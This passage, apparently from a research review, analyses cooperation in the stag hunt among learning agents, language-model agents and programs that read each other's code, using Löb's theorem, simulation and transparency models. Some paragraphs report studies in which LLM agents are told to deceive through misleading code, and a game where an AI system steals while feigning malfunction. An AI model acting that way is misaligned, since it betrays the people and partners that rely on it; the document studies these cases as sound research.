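A partner can also be unreliable because it is still learning, so it sometimes tries hare to see what happens, and its habits change over time. Ganguly and colleagues distinguish this temporary exploration from a lasting change in the partner's behaviour, and point out that an agent can't tell which is happening from the partner's actions alone. An agent that reacts strongly to every failed hunt may give up on a partner that was about to return to stag.

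Their remedy, smaller learning steps when the partner is hard to predict, applies only to what the agent learns from its own stag hunts. The agent keeps a running estimate p̂ of the partner's probability of hunting stag. After each stag hunt, it compares its payoff with the average of its past payoffs and multiplies the difference by

1 / (1 + βp̂(1 − p̂)).

The agent learns least from hunting stag when its partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare, because p̂(1 − p̂) is largest then. Its learning from hunting hare is not slowed.

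Ganguly and colleagues claim that this lowers the cooperation threshold by roughly βp*(1 − p*) / (a − b), where p* is the ordinary threshold. In the running game with β = 1, the threshold would fall from 0.75 to about 0.70. Their table of predictions gives a larger effect than the formula. For a stag hunt that pays 5 for joint stag, −5 for stag alone and 2 for hare, the table lists a fall from 0.70 to 0.58, while the formula gives a fall only to 0.68 (own arithmetic).

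The formula also leaves out the agent's average past payoff, which determines whether damping helps at all. Under their update rule, an agent in the running game becomes more likely to hunt stag when

4p > 3 − (average past payoff − 3) × βp(1 − p).

If the agent has been catching stags and its average is still 4, the threshold at β = 1 is about 0.70, as predicted. If its average is 3, damping has no effect. If failed hunts have pulled the average down to 2, the threshold rises to about 0.79 (own calculation), because a successful stag hunt then gives a reward above the agent's average and damping makes the agent learn less from it.

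Damping can therefore protect cooperation that already exists, but it makes cooperation harder to establish or restore. The average past payoff works much like an adjustable aspiration level. An agent that remembers good hunts can keep hunting stag through a bad period if it ends before the memory fades. Damping therefore suits the problem Ganguly and colleagues study, since they assume that the agents have already learned to hunt stag and ask how to keep them doing so.

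Slowing all learning would not have the same effect. If the agent damped its updates equally after hare and after stag, both sides of the comparison would shrink by the same factor and the threshold would stay at 0.75 (own reasoning). This is consistent with *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination*, the preprint on slow and error-prone learners discussed in the section on fixed aspirations, because its agents already tended towards stag when slow learning helped them.

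The experiments only weakly support the damping rule. Ganguly and colleagues added it to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, and trained agents for 3,000 episodes. In tests with a noisy partner, agents with β = 1 hunted stag more than 92 percent of the time. Ordinary PPO agents did so about 75 percent of the time, and agents with β = −1, which learn more from stag hunts instead of less, did so about 10 percent of the time. The paper doesn't report how many runs these figures are based on.

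The partner in the main test did not learn. At each step it drew a new random probability of hunting stag, which should average one half. If the experiment used payoffs of 5 for hunting stag together, −5 for hunting it alone and 2 for hunting hare, then hunting stag earned 0 on average and hunting hare earned 2 (own arithmetic), so the agents that cooperated most often were making the worse choice for themselves. A persistent stag hunter might lead a learning partner to hunt stag too, but the main test had no such partner.

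### Different meanings of caution

The results of these studies seem to conflict. Risk-averse agents ended at hare in the grid game, whereas Ganguly and colleagues report that a positive β, which stands for risk aversion in their theory, kept agents at stag. Their account of the experiments adds to the confusion by calling the agents with β = 1 risk-seeking. The conflict mostly disappears once one looks at what each parameter changes (thresholds are own arithmetic for the running game):

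| Study | What the designer changes | Example | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | selfish, risk-neutral agent | 0.75 |
| Peysakhovich and Lerer | weight on the partner's reward | equal weights | 0.38 |
| *Deterministic dynamics* | weight on above-average returns | w = 4 | 0.43 |
| *Deterministic dynamics* | weight on above-average returns | w = 0.25 | 0.92 |
| *Strategically Robust* | caution about the partner's action | τ = 1 in its formula | 0.97 |
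| Ganguly and colleagues | penalty for variable payoffs | β = 0.1 | 0.79 |
| Ganguly and colleagues | smaller updates after stag | β = 1, past average of 4 | 0.70 |
| Ganguly and colleagues | smaller updates after stag | β = 1, past average of 2 | 0.79 |

Every form of caution about payoffs raises the threshold, and optimism lowers it, as the entropic theory also predicts. Ganguly and colleagues propose a remedy that changes how the agent learns rather than its attitude to payoffs, so its success would not contradict the grid experiment.

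Studies disagree about what a robust agent should do when its partner stops hunting stag. In the grid game, a robust agent maintains its payoff by hunting hare, whereas Ganguly and colleagues consider an agent robust if it keeps hunting stag. Which is better depends on whether the partner will return. Suppose a partner in the running game hunts hare for ten rounds and then returns to stag for good, but only if the agent is still hunting stag. By continuing to hunt stag, the agent gives up a payoff of 30 from hares, then gains 1 more per round than hare would have given it. It earns more overall only if cooperation lasts for more than 30 further rounds (own arithmetic). Switching to hare is the better policy in a short interaction or with a partner that may never return.

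A designer could try to get both kinds of robustness from an agent that persists for a limited time and then switches, but none of these experiments tests such an agent. They compare agents trained with different fixed or slowly changing settings, mostly with partners that are either copies of the agent or don't respond to it.

### Language models and one-word messages

Unlike the learners above, agents built on large language models have been trained on text about cooperation, and often about the stag hunt itself, and they can process written rules before their first move. Further training can change their behaviour by altering the model's weights, and the effect lasts into later games. Their behaviour can also change within a conversation, while the weights stay fixed, because the model responds to the record of earlier rounds and messages. This effect ends when the record is gone.

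In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had language models play a four-player stag hunt. Without messages, none cooperated. When each model could send one word, cooperation rose to 48.3 percent. The messages were not binding and did not change the payoffs.

A word can change the outcome because a hunter's choice depends on what it expects of the others. With the payoffs of the running game, if a stag hunt needs all four players, hunting stag is the better choice only for a player who believes that each of the others will do so with a probability above about 0.91. If players cooperated 48.3 percent of the time but independently of each other, a stag hunter would find all three companions in only 11 percent of hunts and earn about 0.45 on average, much less than a hare is worth. If the messages led all the players in a group to the same choice, 48.3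 percent of groups would catch a stag and the average payoff across all groups would be about 3.5 (own arithmetic). The cooperation rate alone therefore doesn't show how well the messages work, because the result also depends on whether the players in each group make the same choice.

The payoffs also affect how credible a message is. In the running example, a player who plans to hunt hare gets 3 whatever the others do, so it has no reason to announce stag falsely. In stag hunts where a hare is worth more when the others hunt stag, that player would gain by persuading them to do so, and its promise to hunt stag would be less convincing (own reasoning).

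Madmoun and Lahlou also found that training agents on a curriculum of increasingly complex games lowered their payoffs by 27.4 percent in a repeated game where players contribute to a common fund and can punish each other. They suggest that games in which defection is the equilibrium taught the agents to be pessimistic about others. In a stag hunt, such pessimism could be self-fulfilling, because an agent that doubts its partners hunts hare and so confirms their doubts about it.

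In larger groups, each agent needs more confidence in the others before stag is the better choice. Suppose ten agents each get 20 if all ten hunt stag, a stag hunter gets nothing otherwise, and a hare is always worth 12. Stag is better only if each of the other nine hunts it with a probability above about 0.945. At 90 percent each, a high rate of cooperation in most experiments, a stag hunter would get 7.7 on average. Even if eight of the nine were certain to hunt stag, the ninth would have to do so with a probability above 0.6 (own arithmetic). A group of this size can hardly reach stag through small increases in each agent's cooperation. It needs something that moves all ten together, such as a message that everyone sees and believes, or a way for each agent to check what the others will do.

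## Reading the other agent's code

An agent can falsely promise to hunt stag, and the agent that receives the promise has no way to check it. If both agents are computer programs, each can instead read the other's code before it acts.

Suppose two hunters each write a program to play the stag hunt for them. Each program reads the other's code and then picks stag or hare, and the hunters get the usual payoffs. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a set of such programs where no player gains by submitting a different one. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had already studied the Prisoner's Dilemma in a similar form in the 1980s.

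Tennenholtz also proved which average payoffs these equilibria can produce. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), they can produce any combination that independent choices could, provided that each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others can force on it. In the running game that payoff is 3, because a hunter can always take a hare. Two programs could, for example, each hunt stag nine times in ten with an exact copy and hunt hare with any other program. Each would earn 3.54 on average, and a hunter who submitted something else would get at most 3 (own arithmetic). So reading code adds equilibria between all hare and all stag, rather than singling out the best one.

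### Hunting stag with an exact copy

The simplest conditional program compares the other program's text with its own. It hunts stag if the two match and hare otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call this program CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014).

If both hunters submit a program that hunts stag when the other program's text matches its own and hunts hare otherwise, each gets 4. A hunter who submits a different program earns at most 3, because the other hunter's program then hunts hare. The same program, with cooperation in place of stag and defection in place of hare, works in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1. Two copies cooperate and earn 3 each, while a player who submits a different program faces defection and earns at most 1.

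This program's weakness is that it compares text, not behaviour. Two versions that differ by a single space will hunt hare with each other, although each would hunt stag with an exact copy of itself. A designer could add a list of acceptable partners, but someone would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it, and Barasz and colleagues wanted programs that could work this out themselves.

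### Hunting stag after finding a proof

Their alternative, FairBot, looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a version that checks every proof up to a fixed length and then stops, so it always finishes. They call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". In a stag hunt, it would hunt hare unless it found a proof that the other program hunts stag.

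When two of these programs meet, they cooperate, as long as the limit on proof length is high enough. This is surprising because each hunts stag only if it can prove that the other does, which depends on what the other can prove about the first, and so on, so the search looks certain to fail. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the programs would do, around 95 percent guessed that they would defect.

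The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic about proof systems that can handle basic arithmetic. If such a system can prove that "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. This implies that a sound system can't prove the first claim about false statements, which is odd because the claim holds for every statement when the system is sound.

If the statement "both programs hunt stag" had a short enough proof, each program would find the proof and hunt stag, so the statement would be true. The proof system can prove this implication from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof, which both programs find, so they hunt stag.

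The theorem's own proof shows how the infinite regress is avoidable. In the case of two hunters it runs roughly as follows:

1. Construct a sentence that means "if this sentence has a proof, both programs hunt stag". Logicians have a standard method for writing sentences that refer to themselves in this way.
2. Suppose the sentence has a proof. Then the system can also prove that both programs hunt stag, by combining the sentence with the fact that it has a proof.
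3. Programs that find such a proof hunt stag. So if the sentence has a proof, both programs hunt stag, which is exactly what the sentence claims. The sentence is therefore true.
4. The first three steps are a proof of the sentence. Since it has a proof, both programs hunt stag.

The argument depends on what the programs do, not how their code looks. Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use somewhat different proof systems.

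The same reasoning can't prove that both programs hunt hare, because a proof of hare doesn't trigger anything in these programs. They hunt hare only when they fail to find a proof of stag.

Critch and colleagues define CUPOD, which reverses this default by cooperating unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, even though it looks like the more trusting program. A proof that they will defect would make them defect, so by Löb's theorem they find one. In the running game, they would get 3 each, while two copies of the program that defects by default would get 4 each.

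If a suspicious program meets a trusting one, the trusting program does worse still. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC, the suspicious program, defects and CUPOD, the trusting one, cooperates. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved this for a particular proof system. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other and every proof into another of the same length, so the two programs must act differently. DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects, so DUPOC must defect and CUPOD must cooperate. Neither program refers to payoffs, so the result carries over to the stag hunt, where the trusting program would get nothing and the suspicious one would get a hare.

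The limit on proof length matters too. Critch and colleagues point out that ten characters are too few to prove even that an always-defecting program will defect, while a billion are plenty. A stag hunter with too low a limit would hunt hare with everyone. Even with a higher limit, it would hunt hare with a partner that always hunts stag if that partner's code were too tangled for a proof within the limit, so partners do better when their code is easy to read.

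### Hunting stag after running the other program

A program could also find out what its partner will do by running the partner's code. But if both programs do this, each run starts another run inside it and neither ever finishes. Caspar Oesterheld solved this problem in 2019 with a program that has a small probability ε of cooperating without running its partner's code. Otherwise, it runs that code with its own source code as input and takes the action that the run outputs.

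If ε is 0.05 and two such programs meet, each nested run has a 5 percent chance of being the last, so the chain ends after about 19 simulations on average (own arithmetic). The last run hunts stag outright, the run above it copies that choice, and so on up to the two original programs, which therefore always hunt stag with each other.

Against a hare hunter, the program hunts stag without first simulating the other agent in 5 percent of hunts and gets nothing, so it earns 2.85 on average instead of 3. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the chain of simulations longer. At ε = 0.01 the program earns 2.97 against a hare hunter but needs about 99 simulations when it plays another program of the same kind (own arithmetic).

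Cooper and colleagues prefer simulation to proofs because it is easy to implement and works on programs such as large neural networks, about which it may be impossible to prove anything useful. But a simulation reveals little about a partner that randomizes. If the partner tosses a coin to choose between stag and hare, the simulated toss doesn't predict the real one, and the simulating program earns about 2.48 on average. A proof-searching program would find no proof that the partner hunts stag, so it would hunt hare and earn 3 (own arithmetic).

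Larger hunting parties are harder to simulate. In a party of three, each program would have to run two others, each of which would run two more. The process is certain to end only if ε is at least one half, and in a party of five only if ε is at least three quarters (own arithmetic). With values that high, the program would be close to an unconditional stag hunter. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. The position of the first number below ε sets the number of levels of simulation, and each simulated program receives a shortened list, so it acts as though it were at an earlier level. They prove that programs of this kind can sustain any achievable outcome in which every player gets more than the others could hold it down to, including a stag hunt with any number of hunters.

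### From a threshold of 0.75 to zero

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, reading code creates a cooperative equilibrium that didn't exist before, because switching to a program that defects now changes what the partner does. In the stag hunt, everyone hunting stag is already an equilibrium, and reading code changes how many agents must hunt stag before others find it worthwhile to join them.

*Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt* (2016) defines a coordination mechanism as something that brings about the better outcome by adding strategies to the game without changing its payoffs. Conditional programs add strategies in this sense. The table gives the average payoff of each program in the running game, and the share of the population that must use it before it does better than always hunting hare, if everyone else always hunts hare (own arithmetic):

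| Program | With its own copy | With one that always hunts stag | With one that always hunts hare | Threshold against hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stag | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Always hare | 3 | 3 | 3 | none |
| Exact copy | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Proof search | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Simulation, ε = 0.05 | 4 | 4 | 2.85 | 0.13 |

The thresholds come from the same comparison as before. Let y be the share of agents with an error-free conditional program in a population of hare hunters. These agents earn 4y + 3(1 − y) = 3 + y, which is more than a hare hunter's 3 for any y above zero. An unconditional stag hunter earns 4y. The difference comes entirely from meetings with hare hunters, where the conditional program takes a hare and so risks nothing.

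For the simulating program the condition is 4y + 3(1 − ε)(1 − y) > 3, which rearranges to

y > 3ε / (1 + 3ε).

This gives a threshold of 0.13 at ε = 0.05 and 0.03 at ε = 0.01. At ε = 1, the program always hunts stag and the threshold is 0.75 again.

Cooperation can spread slowly even when the threshold is zero. A single conditional program among hare hunters never meets another conditional program, so it earns 3, the same as the hare hunters. When conditional programs are a small minority, they rarely meet each other, so their advantage is small. Under the replicator dynamics, their share grows at the rate y²(1 − y). It takes about 92 units of time to rise from 1 to 10 percent, then only about 10 more to reach half (own arithmetic, in the units of the section on copying).

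The simulating program also changes the long-run outcome. In a population of 100 agents with equal error rates, it took about 75 simultaneous errors to leave all hare and about 25 to leave all stag. If agents instead choose between always hunting hare and the simulating program with ε = 0.05, it takes about 13 simultaneous errors to leave all hare and about 87 to return to it. The simulating program is the long-run outcome whenever ε is below one third (own arithmetic).

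Reading code lowers the threshold even more in larger groups. Without code reading, a hunt that needs all five members of a randomly formed group had a threshold of 0.93. If each member's program can read the other four and hunts stag only if all of them will, no one hunts stag and fails, so the threshold is again zero (own arithmetic).

### What reading code leaves in place

Two programs that always hunt hare are still an equilibrium when they can read each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if two actions form an equilibrium of the original game, so do two programs that always take those actions. Each program ignores its input, so a cleverer partner can't change what it does. Kuhle (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, finds that everyone hunting hare also remains an equilibrium when hunters inspect each other's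 preparations instead of code, if nobody ever makes mistakes.

The all-hare equilibrium is less secure than in the original game, though. A hunter who switched from hare to stag alone lost 3 in that game, whereas switching alone from an always-hare program to an error-free conditional program leaves the hunter's payoff unchanged. Agents that change their programs only when they see an immediate gain would still stay at hare.

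Conditional programs can also end up at hare because they don't recognize each other. Suppose a population contains ten equally common versions of the exact-copy program. Each agent meets its own version one time in ten and earns 3.1 on average, barely more than a hare hunter, although every agent would hunt stag with a copy of itself. Copying the most successful agents would eventually solve this, because the most common version earns the most and would take over. Two designers who each submit a program only once can't rely on that. They still have to choose the same version, and if each picks one of the ten at random, they will end up at hare nine times in ten (own arithmetic).

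Proof search and simulation make this less likely because they respond to behaviour. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) examines whether different such designs work together. A proof-searching program and Oesterheld's simulating program should do so in a stag hunt. If the proof-searching program hunts stag, the simulating program always does too, either outright or by copying. So if the proof-searching program found a proof that the simulating program hunts stag, it would hunt stag, and the simulating program would too. Löb's theorem therefore applies as before (own reasoning). But an exact-copy program would hunt hare with both of them.

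Barasz and colleagues list coordination games among their open problems. They note that the natural counterparts of FairBot turn any finite game between them into a coordination or bargaining game, but they don't show how to resolve it. The stag hunt is one of the easier cases because both hunters agree that the best outcome is for everyone to hunt stag. In a game with two equally good outcomes, or one where each player prefers a different outcome, the designers would also have to agree on which outcome their programs should try to prove.

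### Drift towards unconditional cooperation

Once everyone hunts stag, a proof-searching program earns the same payoff as one that always hunts stag. Nothing then keeps the conditional programs in the population, and unconditional ones could gradually replace them by chance or because they use slightly less computing time.

In the stag hunt this does little harm. Suppose hare hunters make up a share h of the population. Conditional programs earn 4 − h, unconditional stag hunters earn 4 − 4h, and hare hunters earn 3. Conditional programs always earn more than hare hunters, so as long as any conditional programs remain, a large population of imitators returns to stag from every mix. If none remain, hare hunters can take over only if they make up more than a quarter of the population, as in the original game (own arithmetic).

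In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defectors can exploit unconditional cooperators. With payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, a rare defector earns 4 from each unconditional cooperator and 1 from each conditional program, so it does better than both when unconditional cooperators exceed two thirds of the population. Suppose 90 percent are unconditional cooperators, 9 percent are conditional programs and 1 percent are defectors. Under the replicator dynamics, defectors rise to about 70 percent before they run out of partners to exploit, and the conditional programs take over only after that. If drift had already eliminated the conditional programs, defection would be permanent. In the running game, hare hunters die out from the same starting mix (own calculation).

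Duclaux and colleagues' simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma include this kind of drift. They calculated the outcome of every pairing among eight programs, then applied the replicator dynamics from randomly drawn starting mixes. Every population ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. In some populations only DUPOC survived, but in most it coexisted with a program that always cooperates and one called TitForTatBot. The three earn the same among themselves, but defectors can invade a population of unconditional cooperators, while none of the eight programs does better than DUPOC in a population of DUPOC.

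Barasz and colleagues consider it a flaw that FairBot cooperates with unconditional cooperators. Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its partner will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore exploits unconditional cooperators, earning 4 from each instead of 3. This also stops the drift, because unconditional cooperators earn nothing from it. In the running game, the second check would make PrudentBot take a hare when it met an unconditional stag hunter, lowering its own payoff from 4 to 3 and its partner's from 4 to 0 (own arithmetic). FairBot needs no such correction in a stag hunt, since the best reply to a partner who is certain to hunt stag is to hunt stag too.

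### Programs written by language models

Programs that analyze other programs have been hard to write in practice. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), entrants in a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament could read each other's source code, but analysis of that code was so fragile that the top finishers ignored it. A later tournament gave entrants a safe way to simulate their opponents instead.

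Language models may change this because they can read and write code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models can predict what a program will do. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked 12 models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. They checked the models' answers by running the programs.

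To make sure that the models weren't just recognizing famous strategies by name, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also removed the comments and replaced the names of the strategies, and in a third version scrambled nearly all the names in the code. The table shows the share of correct predictions for some of the models:

| Model and method | Original code | Strategy names replaced | Nearly all names scrambled |
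|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The best models lost only a few percentage points when the names were removed, so they must have largely followed the logic of the code. Step-by-step reasoning helped a great deal, and programs that randomize were harder to predict. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to what current models can do.

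The test is also easier than the task a conditional program faces. An unconditional cooperator and a program that returns defection for defection both cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates, so a model can get a perfect score without telling them apart. The test omits the circular case in which each program's action depends on its reading of the other.

In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote the programs themselves. Each pair played ten stages. In every stage both agents wrote a Python program, and the two programs then played ten rounds of a game with access to each other's code. Before writing the next program, each agent could study its opponent's previous one and the results so far. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the agents one of three goals:

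- **Payoff maximizers** tried only to get the highest score.
- **Cooperative maximizers** did the same but had to avoid deceiving or exploiting their opponent.
- **Deceptive maximizers** had instructions to deceive where it helped, including through misleading code.

They played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid and collect coins of two colours. A player gains one point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses two when the opponent takes one of that colour, so cooperation means leaving the other player's coins alone.

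All three types generally did best when paired with a cooperative maximizer. The other types exploited it only moderately, and the deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. The programs read their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, and mostly settled on variants of returning cooperation for cooperation and defection for defection. Ten rounds of repetition let agents react to each other's moves in this way even when they can't read code. Code was visible in all the reported comparisons between agent types, so they don't show how much of the cooperation came from reading it.

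Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs of each pairing in the replicator dynamics, starting with equal shares of the three types. In the Coin Game, the payoff maximizers took over from every starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative maximizers and of deceptive maximizers were each stable, so which type won depended on the starting mix. This resembles a stag hunt between types of agent, but it supports cooperation only weakly, since deception could also last.

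Neither game was a stag hunt, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner list testing only these two games as a limitation. In both, a player can gain at the expense of a cooperative partner, which gives an agent a reason to write misleading code. In the running game, a program that appears to hunt stag but hunts hare earns 3, the same as one that openly hunts hare and 1 less than if it had hunted stag. Deception should therefore be less of a problem there than misreading the code of a partner willing to hunt stag (own reasoning).

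## Partial, mistaken and costly inspection, and inspection of learned policies

A conditional program that inspects its partner without error or loss of payoff never hunts stag alone, so it can spread among hare hunters from any starting share. In practice, inspection can be wrong, reduce the inspector's payoff, or reveal only part of what the other program will do. Neural networks are even harder to inspect because their "code" is mostly a long list of numbers.

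### Misreadings

Suppose a conditional program hunts stag if it classifies its partner as another conditional program, and hare if it classifies its partner as a hare hunter. Each classification is wrong with probability e, independently of the others.

Against a hare hunter, the conditional program goes after stag by mistake with probability e and gets nothing, so it earns 3(1 − e) on average. When two conditional programs meet, both read correctly with probability (1 − e)² and get 4 each. A program that misreads its partner takes a hare, which adds 3e to its average. If a share y of the population uses the conditional program and the rest always hunt hare, the conditional program does better than hare when

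y[4(1 − e)² + 3e] + (1 − y) × 3(1 − e) > 3,

which rearranges to

y > 3e / (1 − 2e + 4e²).

The table gives this threshold and the average payoff of conditional programs when nobody else is left (own arithmetic):

| Chance of a misreading | Threshold against hare | Payoff among their own kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 3.95 |
| 0.05 | 0.16 | 3.76 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 / 0.84 = 0.36 | 3.54 |
| 0.20 | 0.79 | 3.16 |
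| 0.25 | 0.75 / 0.75 = 1 | 3.00 |

At e = 0.25, conditional programs do no better than hare hunters, even when the whole population is conditional. A program that has read its partner correctly still needs the partner to read it correctly, which happens with probability 1 − e, and stag is worth hunting only if that probability is above 0.75, the ordinary cooperation threshold. The same threshold explains the figure of 0.36. At that share, 83 percent of the partners that look like conditional programs are conditional programs, and 90 percent of those read the other program correctly, so a program that decides to hunt stag finds a stag-hunting partner 75 percent of the time.

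When e is above about 0.19, the threshold is higher than 0.75, so agents that always hunt stag would spread more easily than agents that inspect their partners this badly. When e is below about 0.13, the threshold is below 0.5, so the mistake-counting method from the section on rare mistakes favours the conditional program over hare in the long run (own arithmetic).

The two ways to misread a partner have different effects. If a program sometimes mistakes a conditional partner for a hare hunter but never the reverse, it catches fewer stags, but its threshold stays at zero as long as these mistakes occur less than a quarter of the time. If it sometimes mistakes a hare hunter for a conditional partner but never the reverse, the threshold at a 10 percent error rate is 0.3 / 1.3, or 0.23 (own arithmetic). This second mistake keeps a small minority of conditional programs from growing, because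 they mostly meet hare hunters. A program that hunts stag only after finding a proof makes only the first kind of mistake, provided its proof system is sound.

Errors matter much more in larger groups. Suppose a hunt needs five programs, and each hunts stag only if it reads the other four as willing. A program that decides to hunt stag succeeds only if the other four do too, which takes 16 correct readings. Stag is worth hunting only if (1 − e)¹⁶ is above 0.75, so the highest tolerable error rate falls from 25 percent to about 1.8 percent (own arithmetic).

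### Inspection that costs something

Suppose inspection is perfect but reduces the inspecting agent's payoff by k in each meeting. A conditional program then earns 4y + 3(1 − y) − k, or 3 + y − k, which beats hare only when y is above k. If k is 0.1, more than ten agents in a hundred have to use the program before it starts to spread. If inspection also has an error rate of 0.1, the threshold is 0.4 / 0.84, or about 0.48.

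Taking more than one reading can still be worthwhile. Suppose each reading costs 0.05 and is wrong one time in ten. A single reading gives a threshold of about 0.42. Using the majority result of three independent readings costs three times as much, but it cuts the error rate to 2.8 percent and the threshold to 0.25 (own arithmetic).

Inspection stops being worth its cost once it has made hare hunters rare. If hare hunters make up a share h of the population and inspection costs k, a conditional program earns 4 − h − k and an unconditional stag hunter earns 4 − 4h. The unconditional hunter does better when h is below k/3, which is about 3 percent at a cost of 0.1. Unconditional stag hunters then displace the conditional programs, and the population loses its protection against a large switch to hare. Misreadings give unconditional stag hunters the same advantage even when inspection is free.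 Among conditional programs that err one time in ten, an unconditional stag hunter earns 3.6 and a conditional program earns 3.54, if the programs recognize both types equally well (own arithmetic).

Losing inspectors is more serious in games where a player can profit from misplaced trust. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies a game in which Alice decides whether to trust an AI system made by a company called Bobble, which may have instructed the system to steal from her while pretending to malfunction. Alice can pay to simulate the system before deciding. If she always did, Bobble would never cheat and she could stop paying for simulations, but Bobble would then have reason to cheat. In one equilibrium, Bobble cheats 7 percent of the time, which isn't often enough to stop Alice from cooperating. If simulation is too expensive, the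 game becomes equivalent to one without it.

In the running example, a hunter gains nothing by betraying a trusting partner, so trusting blindly is safe once enough hunters do it, as long as they don't make too many mistakes.

The inspected agent may also want to share the cost. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) notes that a player who wants to earn trust might make its robot easier to understand or subsidize the simulation. In the running game, a willing stag hunter could pay up to 1 per meeting for this, because a share of the stag is worth 1 more than a hare (own arithmetic).

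### Transparency maps and undetectable deviations

A fixed error rate is a crude model of inspection, since some programs are easier to confuse than others. Duclaux and colleagues propose a more general model, in which a program receives a belief about its partner instead of the partner's code. The belief is a list of probabilities for all the programs that the partner might be, and a transparency map specifies which belief each possible partner produces. Under full transparency, the belief assigns probability 1 to the partner's actual program. Under no transparency, every partner produces the same belief, so choosing a program amounts to choosing an action.

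In this model, the same partner always produces the same belief. Repeating the inspection helped against random misreadings, but it would not correct a misleading signal here.

A program also needs a rule for acting on an uncertain belief. Duclaux and colleagues give each program a caution parameter, α. The program cooperates if it believes there is at least an α probability that its partner is one it would cooperate with if it knew the partner's identity. In the running game, the payoffs suggest setting α to 0.75, provided such partners would hunt stag, but the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma don't suggest a value in this way.

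Their main theorem about partial transparency concerns agents that can change what they do without changing what their partner observes. A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program it might submit and any belief that program might receive, it could submit another program that looks the same to the partner but takes any action the player chooses. If both players have undetectable deviations, the pure equilibria of the game between programs lead to exactly the same outcomes as the pure equilibria of the original game.

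Suppose two programs are in equilibrium, but the first program's action is not a best reply to the second's. The first player could substitute a program that looks identical but takes a better action. The second program would receive the same belief and act as before, so the first player would gain, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

Under the theorem, mutual defection is the only equilibrium left in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but all stag and all hare both remain equilibria in a stag hunt. Poor transparency therefore can't remove the cooperative equilibrium, but it can stop conditional programs from making that equilibrium easier to reach.

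To see how, suppose a share m of the population uses a program that looks exactly like the conditional program but hunts hare. Conditional programs now do better than hare hunters only if

4y + 3(1 − y − m) > 3,

or y > 3m. They have to make up more than three quarters of the programs that look like them, which is the ordinary threshold applied to a smaller group. As with false promises, disguise gains a hare hunter nothing in the running game, but in the easier stag hunt with payoffs 4, 0, 3 and 1, disguise raises its payoff against a conditional program from 1 to 3 (own arithmetic).

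### Experiments with partial transparency

Duclaux and colleagues tested partial transparency with the eight-program library from their earlier simulations. Two programs each play one fixed action, four simulate their partner against fixed test programs, and two search for proofs. The programs played a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets −1.

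The beliefs gave most weight to programs close to the true one. Duclaux and colleagues measured closeness by behaviour and by syntax. The behavioural measure is the number of the eight programs that two programs would treat differently. The syntactic measure is the number of edits needed to turn one program's code structure into the other's, relative to the size of the larger program.

They then measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the partner's identity that the signal removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits of information, so a transparency level of 0.5 means that the signal supplies 1.5 bits on average (own arithmetic). For each of 101 levels and several degrees of caution, they listed the equilibria and ran the replicator dynamics from randomly drawn starting mixes. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was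 an equilibrium:

| Caution, α | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

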